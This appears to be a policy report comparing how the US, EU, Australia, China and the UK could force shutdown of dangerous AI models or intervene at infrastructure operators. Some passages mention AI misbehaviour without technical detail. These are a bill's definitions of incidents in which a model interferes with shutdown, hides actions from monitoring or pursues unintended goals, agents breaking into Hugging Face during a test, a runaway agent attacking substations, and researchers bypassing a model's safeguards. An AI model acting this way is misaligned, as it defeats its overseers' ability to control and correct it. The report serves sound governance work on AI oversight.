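California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). California's law, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to alert an authority. New York's law sets a 72-hour limit but does not take effect until January 2027.

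These laws would not help Britain much in variant (a) of the worked scenario, in which the agents run on a US developer's servers. California's definition of an incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage, so the developer might have no duty to report an attack that had so far only cut off electricity. If it did report the attack, the report would go to California officials, who have no obvious reason to alert the UK government.

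The White House has tried to stop other states from following. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate leader that a bill requiring reports within 15 days was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would create a federal reporting duty and, as introduced, bar states from imposing their own. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

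Trump's approach relies on cooperation. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to design a secret test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under a separate clause, none of this authorises compulsory licensing.

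The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and told officials to help local utilities and rural hospitals get better defensive tools. It contains no procedure for withdrawing a dangerous model already in use, though the administration forced a developer to withdraw two models ten days after Trump signed it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and how Amazon's chief executive told the government.

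At 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable and Mythos models. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. On 26 June the department let a list of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

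The legal basis was doubtful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably relied on its export regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Officials can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect, and had previously done so to stop sales of advanced chips to China. But Fable's customers sent requests to Anthropic's servers and got answers back without receiving the model itself, and American export law has not traditionally treated such remote access as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cover remote access, presumably because members doubted that the law already did.

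Anthropic complied, so no court tested the government's reading. That reading has another weakness, according to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review. In May 2025 the administration had itself cancelled the rule that would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a model, on the export control list.

It is also doubtful whether there was an emergency. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later tested weaker models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.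 The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases and promised closer cooperation.

The episode shows that the US government can have a model switched off worldwide in an evening, probably far faster than British ministers could write emergency regulations. If the attackers in variant (a) were using Fable, a similar order would stop them, but defenders could lose the model too. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the June ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries, who would include the NCSC's specialists if they were using the model.

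Export controls would also be poorly suited to stopping an AI agent that acted without instruction. If an agent belonging to a company in Ohio got out of control and attacked British substations, there might be no foreign customer to cut off. The Commerce Department could still send the developer a letter, and the developer might well obey it, but the legal argument would be even weaker than it was in June.

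The government has since used informal pressure. It asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The wider release followed about two weeks later. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress argues that, after the June ban, the framework amounts to licensing in practice. A developer that has seen a competitor suddenly lose its best model will probably be reluctant to refuse a voluntary test.

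Secrecy creates a practical problem for allies. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists as unanswered whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. AISI's testing depends on developers sharing their models.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would replace this improvisation with a written procedure. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

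The bill would apply to AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would cover a system only if the company also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update these definitions every year.

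Companies covered by the definition would have to be able to stop a model running, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report an incident, which is too long to help stop an attack under way and much longer than the 24 hours in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

CISA would also have to consider milder measures for milder risks, such as requiring a company to slow the model down, disable one of its abilities, or move customers to an earlier version. Officials would have to assess whether a measure could itself disrupt critical infrastructure. A British hospital could then lose the newest model but keep some AI assistance, a possibility the June order did not allow for.

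The homeland security secretary could issue an emergency order only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which have no damage threshold, include a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

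If criminals were deliberately directing the agents in variant (a), the damage test might be the only one that clearly applied. If the power cut cost each home $25 an hour (an invented figure), the 400,000 homes would together lose $10 million an hour. Losses starting at 09:00 would not reach the $100 million threshold until 19:00, and the secretary could not act on that ground before then. If the agents were acting without instruction, the secretary could issue an order as soon as officials were satisfied of that.

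A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. It would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, which would help investigators find out what had happened.

Companies could face penalties of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is about 15 days' income from the model. A developer earning $50 billion a year makes $20 million in three and a half hours, so the largest companies might fear a court order or the loss of the government's goodwill more than the penalty.

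The bill has two serious gaps. Its definition of an incident excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether that definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Officials could argue that the break-in counted because it happened outside the test, but they should not have to win that argument during an attack. The bill as currently written also does not affect open-weight models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

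In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a senior Republican, also supports requiring developers to have a kill switch. Other proposals are competing for Congress's time in the same few weeks. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported plans for a separate Senate bill.

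If Congress runs out of time, the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The accord he signed with the heads of the main AI companies in September relies largely on voluntary steps such as safety audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

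### American infrastructure operators

The US federal government's powers over infrastructure vary by industry. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order electricity companies to take protective measures for up to 15 days at a time. No president is known to have declared one. The power covers the high-voltage system, so it would probably not extend to local distributors like those in the worked scenario. The energy secretary has often used an older law to keep power stations running, including an ageing coal plant in Michigan in 2025.

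Federal officials can also act quickly after an embarrassing failure. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel pipeline to the eastern United States. Within three weeks the agency responsible for pipeline security ordered operators to report cyber incidents, a step that had previously been voluntary.

Water systems are much less protected. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and industry groups sued. In an American version of the worked scenario, the federal government might therefore be able to stop the AI model but have little authority over the water company.

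### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal power over the most capable models. It covers any developer that offers its model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of such models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Developers that signed a voluntary code of practice have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

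The word "irreversible" does not fit power cuts well. If engineers restored the supply on Monday evening, a developer could argue that nothing irreversible had happened. The developer might still have to report a cybersecurity breach, but would have until Saturday to do so.

The Commission can ask a developer to fix a problem, restrict its model, or withdraw it from the EU market. It has been able to enforce such requests since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply with the Act. The EU has postponed until December 2027 its rules for high-risk AI systems, including systems that help run electricity and water networks safely.

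The procedure was designed to deal with an unsafe product rather than an attack in progress. A developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides, although officials can skip this step in urgent cases. Officials can also demand documents, test the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. An experienced official could probably shorten the process to a day or two, but nobody is known to have tried, and there is no public record of the Commission withdrawing a model.

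Italy's data protection authority came closer in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The authority used privacy law and was not responding to an emergency. The order worked because OpenAI wanted to keep doing business in Italy. But people there could still use ChatGPT by making their connection appear to come from another country, and an attacker could do the same.

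The EU leaves oversight of infrastructure operators mostly to its member states. Under the NIS2 Directive, which replaced the law on which Britain based its NIS Regulations, operators must give a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller report within 72 hours and usually a final one within a month. National authorities can give operators binding instructions. Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, and many were late.

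EU bodies help countries coordinate. The EU-CyCLONe network connects the national officials who manage large cyber crises, and a plan adopted in June 2025 sets out who should contact whom. Since February 2025, the Cyber Solidarity Act has provided for a reserve of private security firms that member states can call on when their own specialists are overwhelmed. Britain has no equivalent reserve to use if several companies need help at once.

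Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of connected products sold in the EU have also had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. These reports could be more useful than an incident report from an AI developer, because one flaw in a widely used controller might connect attacks on several companies.

### Australia

Australia has no general duty on AI developers to report incidents and no law for withdrawing a model. In December 2025 its government decided to rely mainly on existing laws instead of the compulsory AI rules it had been considering. Its distinctive power applies to the victims of an attack.

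Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers 11 sectors, including energy, water, health care, food and data storage. Operators must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it significantly affects the service, and within 72 hours if the impact is less serious. In 2021, Parliament added powers that let the home affairs minister authorise three kinds of government action, each more intrusive than the last.

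1. Officials can require a company to give them information about the incident.
2. They can direct it to do something, or to stop doing it. The minister must first be satisfied that the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident properly.
3. If a direction would not work, the Australian Signals Directorate, the counterpart of GCHQ, can enter the company's systems and act itself. Its staff may change or remove software and disconnect computers. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree.

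All three powers require a serious threat to the country's stability, defence or security, and a finding that no other regulatory system would provide a practical response. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days. Ignoring a direction can lead to two years in prison, which may give managers a stronger reason to comply than a fine paid by the company.

In the worked scenario, the minister could order a distributor to disconnect its remote controls, as the British energy secretary can. If the company had lost its own specialists, the directorate could do the technical work itself. The Act also appears to allow directions to another asset in one of the 11 sectors, so the minister might be able to direct the data centre in variant (b) even though its own systems were working normally. The powers cover variant (c) because officials would be protecting the victim's network and would not need to find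 every copy of the model.

These powers may still not fully cover incidents caused by an AI system. Since 2024 the minister has been able to authorise information requests and directions for any kind of serious incident, but intervention remains limited to cyber incidents, which the law defines largely by unauthorised access or changes. If an electricity distributor's own AI agent used valid permissions to open switches, lawyers might disagree about whether that was a cyber incident.

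Technology companies opposed the intervention power before Parliament passed it, arguing that government specialists who did not know a complex network could do more harm than good. This is a fair concern in a control room, where a badly chosen command can damage equipment or endanger engineers. But in an extreme case, the alternative is to leave the network to a company that has already failed to protect it.

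There is no public record of the Australian government using the power to intervene. In early 2023 Clare O'Neil, then home affairs minister, complained that the law had been useless after the data breaches at the telecoms company Optus and the insurer Medibank. In both cases the problem was what criminals might do with the stolen data, but the powers covered only the attack itself. This suggests that even a strong emergency power can fail to cover the next emergency. The 2024 changes were partly a response to this gap.

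### China

Chinese officials have been planning for a loss of control over AI since at least September 2024. A safety framework published that month raised the possibility that a future AI could obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In February 2025 the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a revised national emergency plan that included AI security alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyber attacks, whereas Britain's risk register still has no separate acute entry for AI.

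In September 2025, a national standards committee published an incident response guide for companies that provide generative AI services. Under the guide, companies should prepare and rehearse emergency plans, monitor their services, and grade each incident on a four-level scale. During an incident, they should contain the harm, suspending the service if necessary, and report serious cases to the authorities. Afterwards, they should investigate the cause and correct it.

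The guide is not legally binding and mainly covers problems within an AI service, such as harmful content, data leaks and attacks on the service itself. Following it would prepare a company better for switching off a chatbot than for helping an electricity company identify a customer's agents. Still, the guide is more specific than anything the British government has published for AI developers.

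Other Chinese rules are compulsory. Since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have had to report a serious cyber incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. In the worked scenario, a Chinese electricity company that recognised the attack at 06:30 would have to report it by 07:30. The rules would also apply to an AI developer if the incident affected its own network, but it is less clear that they would cover a customer misusing a model that was working normally.

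Chinese officials can order a company to suspend a generative AI service, and companies must pass a security assessment before offering many such services to the public. A policy issued in May 2026 calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents, and officials are drafting a compulsory safety standard, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

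The Chinese state owns most infrastructure operators, so it needs no special power to intervene in them. It has also shown that it can restrict digital services on a large scale. After deadly riots in Urumqi in July 2009, it cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months. During the university entrance exams in June 2025, several leading AI companies stopped their chatbots from reading photographs, apparently to prevent cheating. It is not public whether officials ordered this, but this was a rare example of competing developers switching off the same function at the same time.

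Rules that require fast reporting depend on people being willing to report bad news to their superiors. In 2003 officials in Beijing concealed the number of SARS cases, and the government dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor. The one-hour reporting rule gives managers little time to hide an incident, but it also gives them a reason to play down its severity.

China's security minister, Chen Yixin, seems to regard the system as incomplete. In September 2026 he called for the swift creation of a comprehensive one (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). The Chinese government also cannot recall many of the country's leading models because they are open-weight, a problem the US government mostly does not have.

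### Agreements drafted before a crisis

In variant (a), a British minister needs help from an American company or official, and governments could agree in advance how to ask for it. In September 2024, scientists from China, the United States and other countries met in Venice and proposed emergency preparedness agreements between states. Under these agreements, national AI safety bodies would report incidents to each other, agree on warning signs that call for action, and write contingency plans together.

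The closest precedent comes from nuclear power. After the Chernobyl accident on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. By the end of September, governments had adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of an accident and one on helping the victims. They moved quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already written guidelines on both subjects. The guidelines were voluntary, so they did not help in April, but they saved months of drafting afterwards.

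Governments could adapt an existing arrangement for cybercrime. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention, including Britain and the United States, must keep a contact point open day and night to help with urgent investigations, for example by having data preserved. An AI version could name a duty officer on each side, specify the evidence each request must contain, and commit the receiving government to pass the request to the developer within an hour. The developer could suspend only the suspect accounts for a day while both governments checked the evidence. These limits would make it harder for a government to use a false emergency to silence a critic or hurt a competitor.

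Britain should also ask Washington to promise that allied cyber defenders would keep their access to any model it restricts. Officials did not make that exception on 12 June and could easily forget it again.

An agreement does not guarantee that the other government will take a call in a crisis. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. Britain has much closer relations with the United States than China does, so a British-American agreement has better prospects, and the two countries could start with a short written protocol that needs no treaty. An agreement with China would be harder to reach but would matter if an attack came from a model on a Chinese company's servers.

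### The five systems compared

The table compares these powers with Britain's. "Within reach" means that a government can compel the developer because the developer has staff, servers or a market in that jurisdiction that it does not want to lose.

| | Must AI developers report incidents? | Who can order a model restricted? | Who can step in at an operator? | Has anyone used the power? | Must the developer be within reach? |
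|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not under federal law, but some states require it | Commerce Department, through export controls | Energy secretary for the high-voltage grid, with weaker powers over water | Yes, against Anthropic in June 2026 | Yes, and many leading developers are |
| European Union | Yes, for the most capable models | European Commission, within the EU market | National authorities | No known withdrawal by the Commission | Yes, through its market |
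| Australia | No general duty | Nobody has a power written for this | Home affairs minister, and the signals directorate as a last resort | No known intervention | No, for powers over operators |
| China | Yes, if an incident affects their own networks | Internet regulator and other authorities | The state, which owns most operators | Yes, for internet access, though it is unclear for AI models | Yes, and Chinese developers are |
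| United Kingdom | No general duty | Ministers, if they first make emergency regulations | Energy and environment secretaries, by direction | Never, for emergency regulations | Yes for a developer, no for an operator |

The American and Chinese powers over AI models are strong mainly because the developers are based in those countries, so Britain would not gain the same reach by copying the AI Kill Switch Act. The EU can bargain with access to its market of about 450 million people, though the Commission's orders apply only within that market.

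Powers over data centres and essential-service operators depend on where the site or company is, regardless of who made the model. Orders to operators are the only powers listed here that a medium-sized country can be sure of using against an attack from a foreign model, and Australia has developed them furthest. Britain would not need any other government's agreement to adopt its own version of Australia's power to intervene, but the specialists it would need are already scarce.

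## The case for new UK powers before an incident

The main British proposals for emergency powers over AI differ in who would receive the orders. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants ministers to be able to direct AI developers. A cross-party group of MPs wants ministers to be able to shut down data centres and the AI systems inside them, and a Liberal Democrat peer has proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. The government has rejected a shutdown power but has not ruled out a narrower one.

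### Powers over developers

The Centre's report, *Preparing for AI security incidents*, came out on 30 September 2025, according to a copy of its publications page in Longterm Wiki's *AI*. TIME reported that the Centre timed the report for the Labour Party's annual conference and hoped the government would include its 34 proposals in a long-delayed AI bill.

The Centre based its framework on the UK's approach to biological security. That approach covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks together, because much of the work of spotting and containing a disease is the same in each case. AI-caused emergencies have a similar mix of causes.

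1. Anticipation: the government gets information about threats from frontier AI, so that it can assess risks and plan for particular scenarios.
2. Prevention: the government and companies manage the threats they already know about, in proportion to the danger.
3. Preparation: they regularly test how the whole of society would respond, and leading AI companies take part.
4. Response: ministers have strong legal powers to make AI companies act quickly during an incident.

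Under the main proposals for the bill, AI companies would have to report serious incidents to the government. In a crisis, ministers could make a company hand over information, tell it what to do and, if necessary, restrict access to its models. The Centre also wants regular exercises and a national AI security strategy like the one for biological security.

Some of these powers would do much more harm than others if ministers used them wrongly. A mistaken demand for a developer's records would take up a morning of its staff's time, whereas a mistaken restriction on a model would cut off every hospital and business that uses it. At 09:00 in the worked scenario, officials mostly lack information, so the power to demand it, which is the least risky, may also be the first they need. A bill could let a duty official demand information on reasonable suspicion, and reserve restrictions for a secretary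 of state with better evidence.

The Centre called the present system of voluntary commitments "imperfect and fragile", and events a year later, in September 2026, supported this. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, only to vetted American organisations and had withheld it from AISI. But the White House was restricting foreign access to such models around then, so a British law might have made no difference.

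The government has since taken up parts of the framework, but not the power to restrict access to a model.

### Powers over data centres

In 2026 supporters of emergency powers tried to add them to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled a new clause on "last-resort powers" (UK Parliament, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and one independent signed it. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also backed it, according to TechRound.

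The clause would let ministers make regulations creating a power to shut things down, but it would not itself create that power. If an attack came a week after the Bill became law, the power would probably not exist yet.

Once the regulations were in force, a secretary of state could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, on reasonable grounds for believing three things:

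- something has compromised one or more of the network and information systems that the Bill protects, such as an electricity distributor's;
- an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not it was acting autonomously;
- the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk".

The clause defines a catastrophic risk as one with a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services; significant damage to the UK's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities; or severe, large-scale harm to human life. It sets no number for large-scale disruption, but cutting off 400,000 homes would probably count.

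In one respect, Sobel's clause is better designed than the government's power of direction in the Bill, which concerns risks from the directed company's own systems. The clause would cover a data centre that was working normally while an AI agent used it to attack somebody else. It would apply whether the attack came from criminals or a runaway agent, so ministers would not have to decide which it was.

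But the definition of "used or deployed" leaves a serious gap, because it covers an AI system only if the system is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential-service operators. Suppose the attacker in variant (b) has rented servers in a UK data centre and installed a private copy of a model there. Nobody else uses that copy, so it falls outside the definition, and ministers could not order the data centre to stop it, even though doing so would hurt no innocent users. If the attacker were instead using a popular commercial model at the same site, ministers could shut it down for everyone, which would hurt many innocent users. Adding a few words to the definition, to cover any AI system that someone is using to attack an essential service, would close the gap.

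The clause may also miss small sites because it adopts the Bill's definition of a data centre. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the Bill uses capacity as a stand-in for how essential a site is. A server with eight advanced AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a site just under the Bill's usual threshold of 1 megawatt could hold nearly 100 such servers, enough to run a large team of agents. According to UK Parliament, Baroness Kidron proposed letting Ofcom bring in smaller sites if an incident there would seriously affect the economy or daily life. Her test measures how much the country depends on a site, so it could still miss a small one with a single dangerous customer.

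Before an emergency, data centre operators would have to install whatever equipment a shutdown required, keep a secure channel open to the secretary of state and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Failing in these duties would be a criminal offence. The regulations could let officials close the premises or turn off systems if the secretary of state reasonably believed that someone had committed this offence, was committing it or might be about to.

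The duties before an emergency are the most valuable part of the clause. The duty on reopening is less convincing, because a company that rents out computers may be unable to find out why a customer's agent attacked a power network, and its other customers would be cut off while it tried. Ortega, who designed an incident reporting system for the United States, proposes that a government agency investigate the cause, with extensive access to the model. In Britain, AISI could investigate while the rest of the data centre reopened.

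The secretary of state would have to report to Parliament on any shutdown order, with reasons, within seven days, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Under the clause, an operator could apply to the High Court only if officials had stepped in because of a suspected offence. The court could then confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. A company that simply obeyed a shutdown order would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, which is slower and rarely leads to compensation.

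MPs debated the clause with many others on 16 June 2026, and the Bill went to the Lords without it.

### The Lords amendment and the government's refusal

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in early September. His amendment would have given the state a legal power to step in if an AI model malfunctioned, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* adds that he wanted ministers to be able to shut down data centres when national security was under threat. He called the power a "vital safety net" to stop a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure.

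He argued that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown". The word "clear" makes this accurate, because ministers would have to do a lot before they could use the Civil Contingencies Act.

He also sought a larger role for AISI. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) refers to his separate clause on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for the institute. That clause would have turned a research body into something close to a regulator, so peers could reasonably have supported the shutdown power without supporting the clause.

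The government rejected the shutdown power on 11 September. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said, adding that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson said companies were responsible for making their products safe, and pointed to AISI's research and the Bill's other protections. The Bill had reached Grand Committee, where peers do not vote, so an amendment that ministers oppose cannot pass at that stage.

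The reasons for the refusal are convincing against blocking a foreign model, but they do not address variant (b), in which the AI is running in Britain. Nobody had proposed turning off all AI. Closing one attacker's account in Slough could still help even if the attacker could open another in Frankfurt, because the move might take hours, which the distributors could use to secure their networks.

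Officials said on the same day, however, that the government was exploring whether it needed further "targeted interventions" for the most serious AI risks, as long as these were proportionate. The measures announced in October and November, including the plan for AI agent incidents and the National Agentic Security Unit, would not let ministers order a shutdown.

The government does not oppose AI legislation in principle. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that ministers might make pre-release testing of frontier models a legal requirement. Another ITPro headline from the period described the AI minister as open to regulation, but only if AI put public safety at risk. That condition is sensible for rules that apply to companies every day, but it works badly for an emergency power, because there may be no clear proof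 of danger to the public until the emergency has begun.

### Why supporters want the law first

People have to learn how to switch off a complicated system before they need to do it. On 1 August 2012, software at the American trading firm Knight Capital began sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market after a faulty update. Knight owned the software and the servers and had every reason to hurry, but it had never worked out how to stop them, and staff took about 45 minutes to do so. They did not know the cause, and at one point they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The firm lost more than $460 million.

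A British minister ordering a shutdown would also have to send the order to the right company. One company often owns the data centre building, another rents space there and runs a cloud service, and a third rents computers from the cloud service. The building's owner can cut the power to a room but may not know what is running in it. The cloud company can suspend a single customer. Many cloud services also restart their customers' work at another site when one fails, so if the minister had the building's power cut, the agents could be running again in Ireland minutes later. The order therefore has to go to the cloud company and name the customer's account. Officials would learn this in their first exercise, but might not work it out during an attack.

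The second argument is that an incident may leave no time to pass new laws. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the Centre's report, told TIME that the government might need to act "perhaps within hours" and should not rely on laws that are 20 or 50 years old and were never meant for this technology. Banking offers a comparison. After the run on Northern Rock in September 2007, the government took five months to nationalise the bank, partly because it spent much of that time looking for a private buyer, and then had to rush an Act through Parliament in three days. The Banking Act 2009 gave the authorities permanent powers over failing banks. When the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank got into trouble on a Friday in March 2023, the Bank of England used those powers to sell it to HSBC for £1 by Monday morning.

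The Bank of England already supervised Silicon Valley Bank's British arm, had its figures and knew its managers. A shutdown power would not by itself give ministers a similar relationship with data centres and developers. Without one, they might not know whom to call in an incident, even with all the legal powers they wanted.

Supporters also point out that Parliament examines a law more carefully when it is not reacting to a crisis. The government introduced the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Bill two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it became law in just over a month. It allowed ministers to hold foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. Three years later the Law Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that this power was incompatible with human rights. An AI law written the week after a blackout could easily contain an equally serious flaw. Scrutiny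 was also weak early in the pandemic, when MPs did not vote on the first lockdown rules until weeks after they took effect.

Chatham House applies the same thinking to international agreements. Its paper *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that competition between the US and China makes global coordination on AI close to impossible at present, so states should prepare to make progress after a crisis. Governments already keep draft treaties on arms control, finance and trade ready for when an emergency or scandal makes agreement possible. Britain can draft domestic law now, without waiting for a crisis.

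A law written before an incident can still be flawed. Sobel's clause had months of preparation and the backing of a specialist campaign group, but it would not cover an attacker with a private copy of a model. Australia's emergency powers, passed in 2021, were of little use in the large data thefts of 2022. These examples are a reason to rehearse a new power with the companies it affects before relying on it, and to put details such as size thresholds in regulations that ministers can update quickly with Parliament's approval.

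### Models abroad and open-weight copies

A British power to shut down AI models would apply only within the UK, and most of the models that could cause an emergency run in other countries. The government's argument is therefore largely right in cases where blocking a model in Britain would hurt defenders more than attackers.

Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that a kill switch was a necessary safeguard but solved only half the problem. He said Britain's reliance on foreign technology gives other countries a kill switch over its infrastructure. His company would gain from a policy of buying British, but he has a point. In the June debate, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah reminded ministers that the US government had just withdrawn Anthropic's Fable 5 from foreign users. She also cited the competition regulator's estimate that Amazon and Microsoft together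 hold 70 to 80% of the public cloud market.

A domestic power could still help indirectly. Sobel told the same debate that Greater London is Europe's largest market for data centres, according to UK Parliament. An attack on an American water company might one day run from a data centre in west London, and the US government would then want Britain to stop it within the hour. If ministers could promise that, they could offer it in return for the same promise from Washington.

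Open-weight copies are harder to deal with. Ross Gruetzemacher, an American researcher, divides the worst losses of control into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, his *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI system has fewer ways to attack. If nobody can find all the copies in variant (c), disconnecting a substation's remote controls does more good than any order about the model.

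Shutdown powers could still help against attacks that use open-weight models. The most capable of these models are so large that they need a server with several specialised chips, which few homes have. An attacker who wanted hundreds of copies would probably have to rent or hijack machines in data centres, and some of those might be in Britain. If ministers could have a third of the copies switched off, the attack would continue more slowly, which might give engineers time to secure distributors' networks one by one. But a careful attacker would use machines in countries that ignore British requests, so planners should not rely on this delay.

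A model can also become open against its developer's wishes. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, they could turn variant (a) into variant (c), and no shutdown order could reverse the change. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments strengthen the protection of model weights. Stronger protection would help even if Parliament never created an emergency power.

### Harm to services that depend on the system

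On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of the day. In Britain, people had trouble using Lloyds Bank and the tax authority's website. An order to close a large data centre could have similar effects, and the minister giving it might not know in advance which services would fail.

Sobel's clause does not require ministers to consider this. It would let them order the shutdown of an AI system rather than a whole site, which is better, but it has no milder options, such as slowing a model down or suspending one customer. The American AI Kill Switch Act would include such options.

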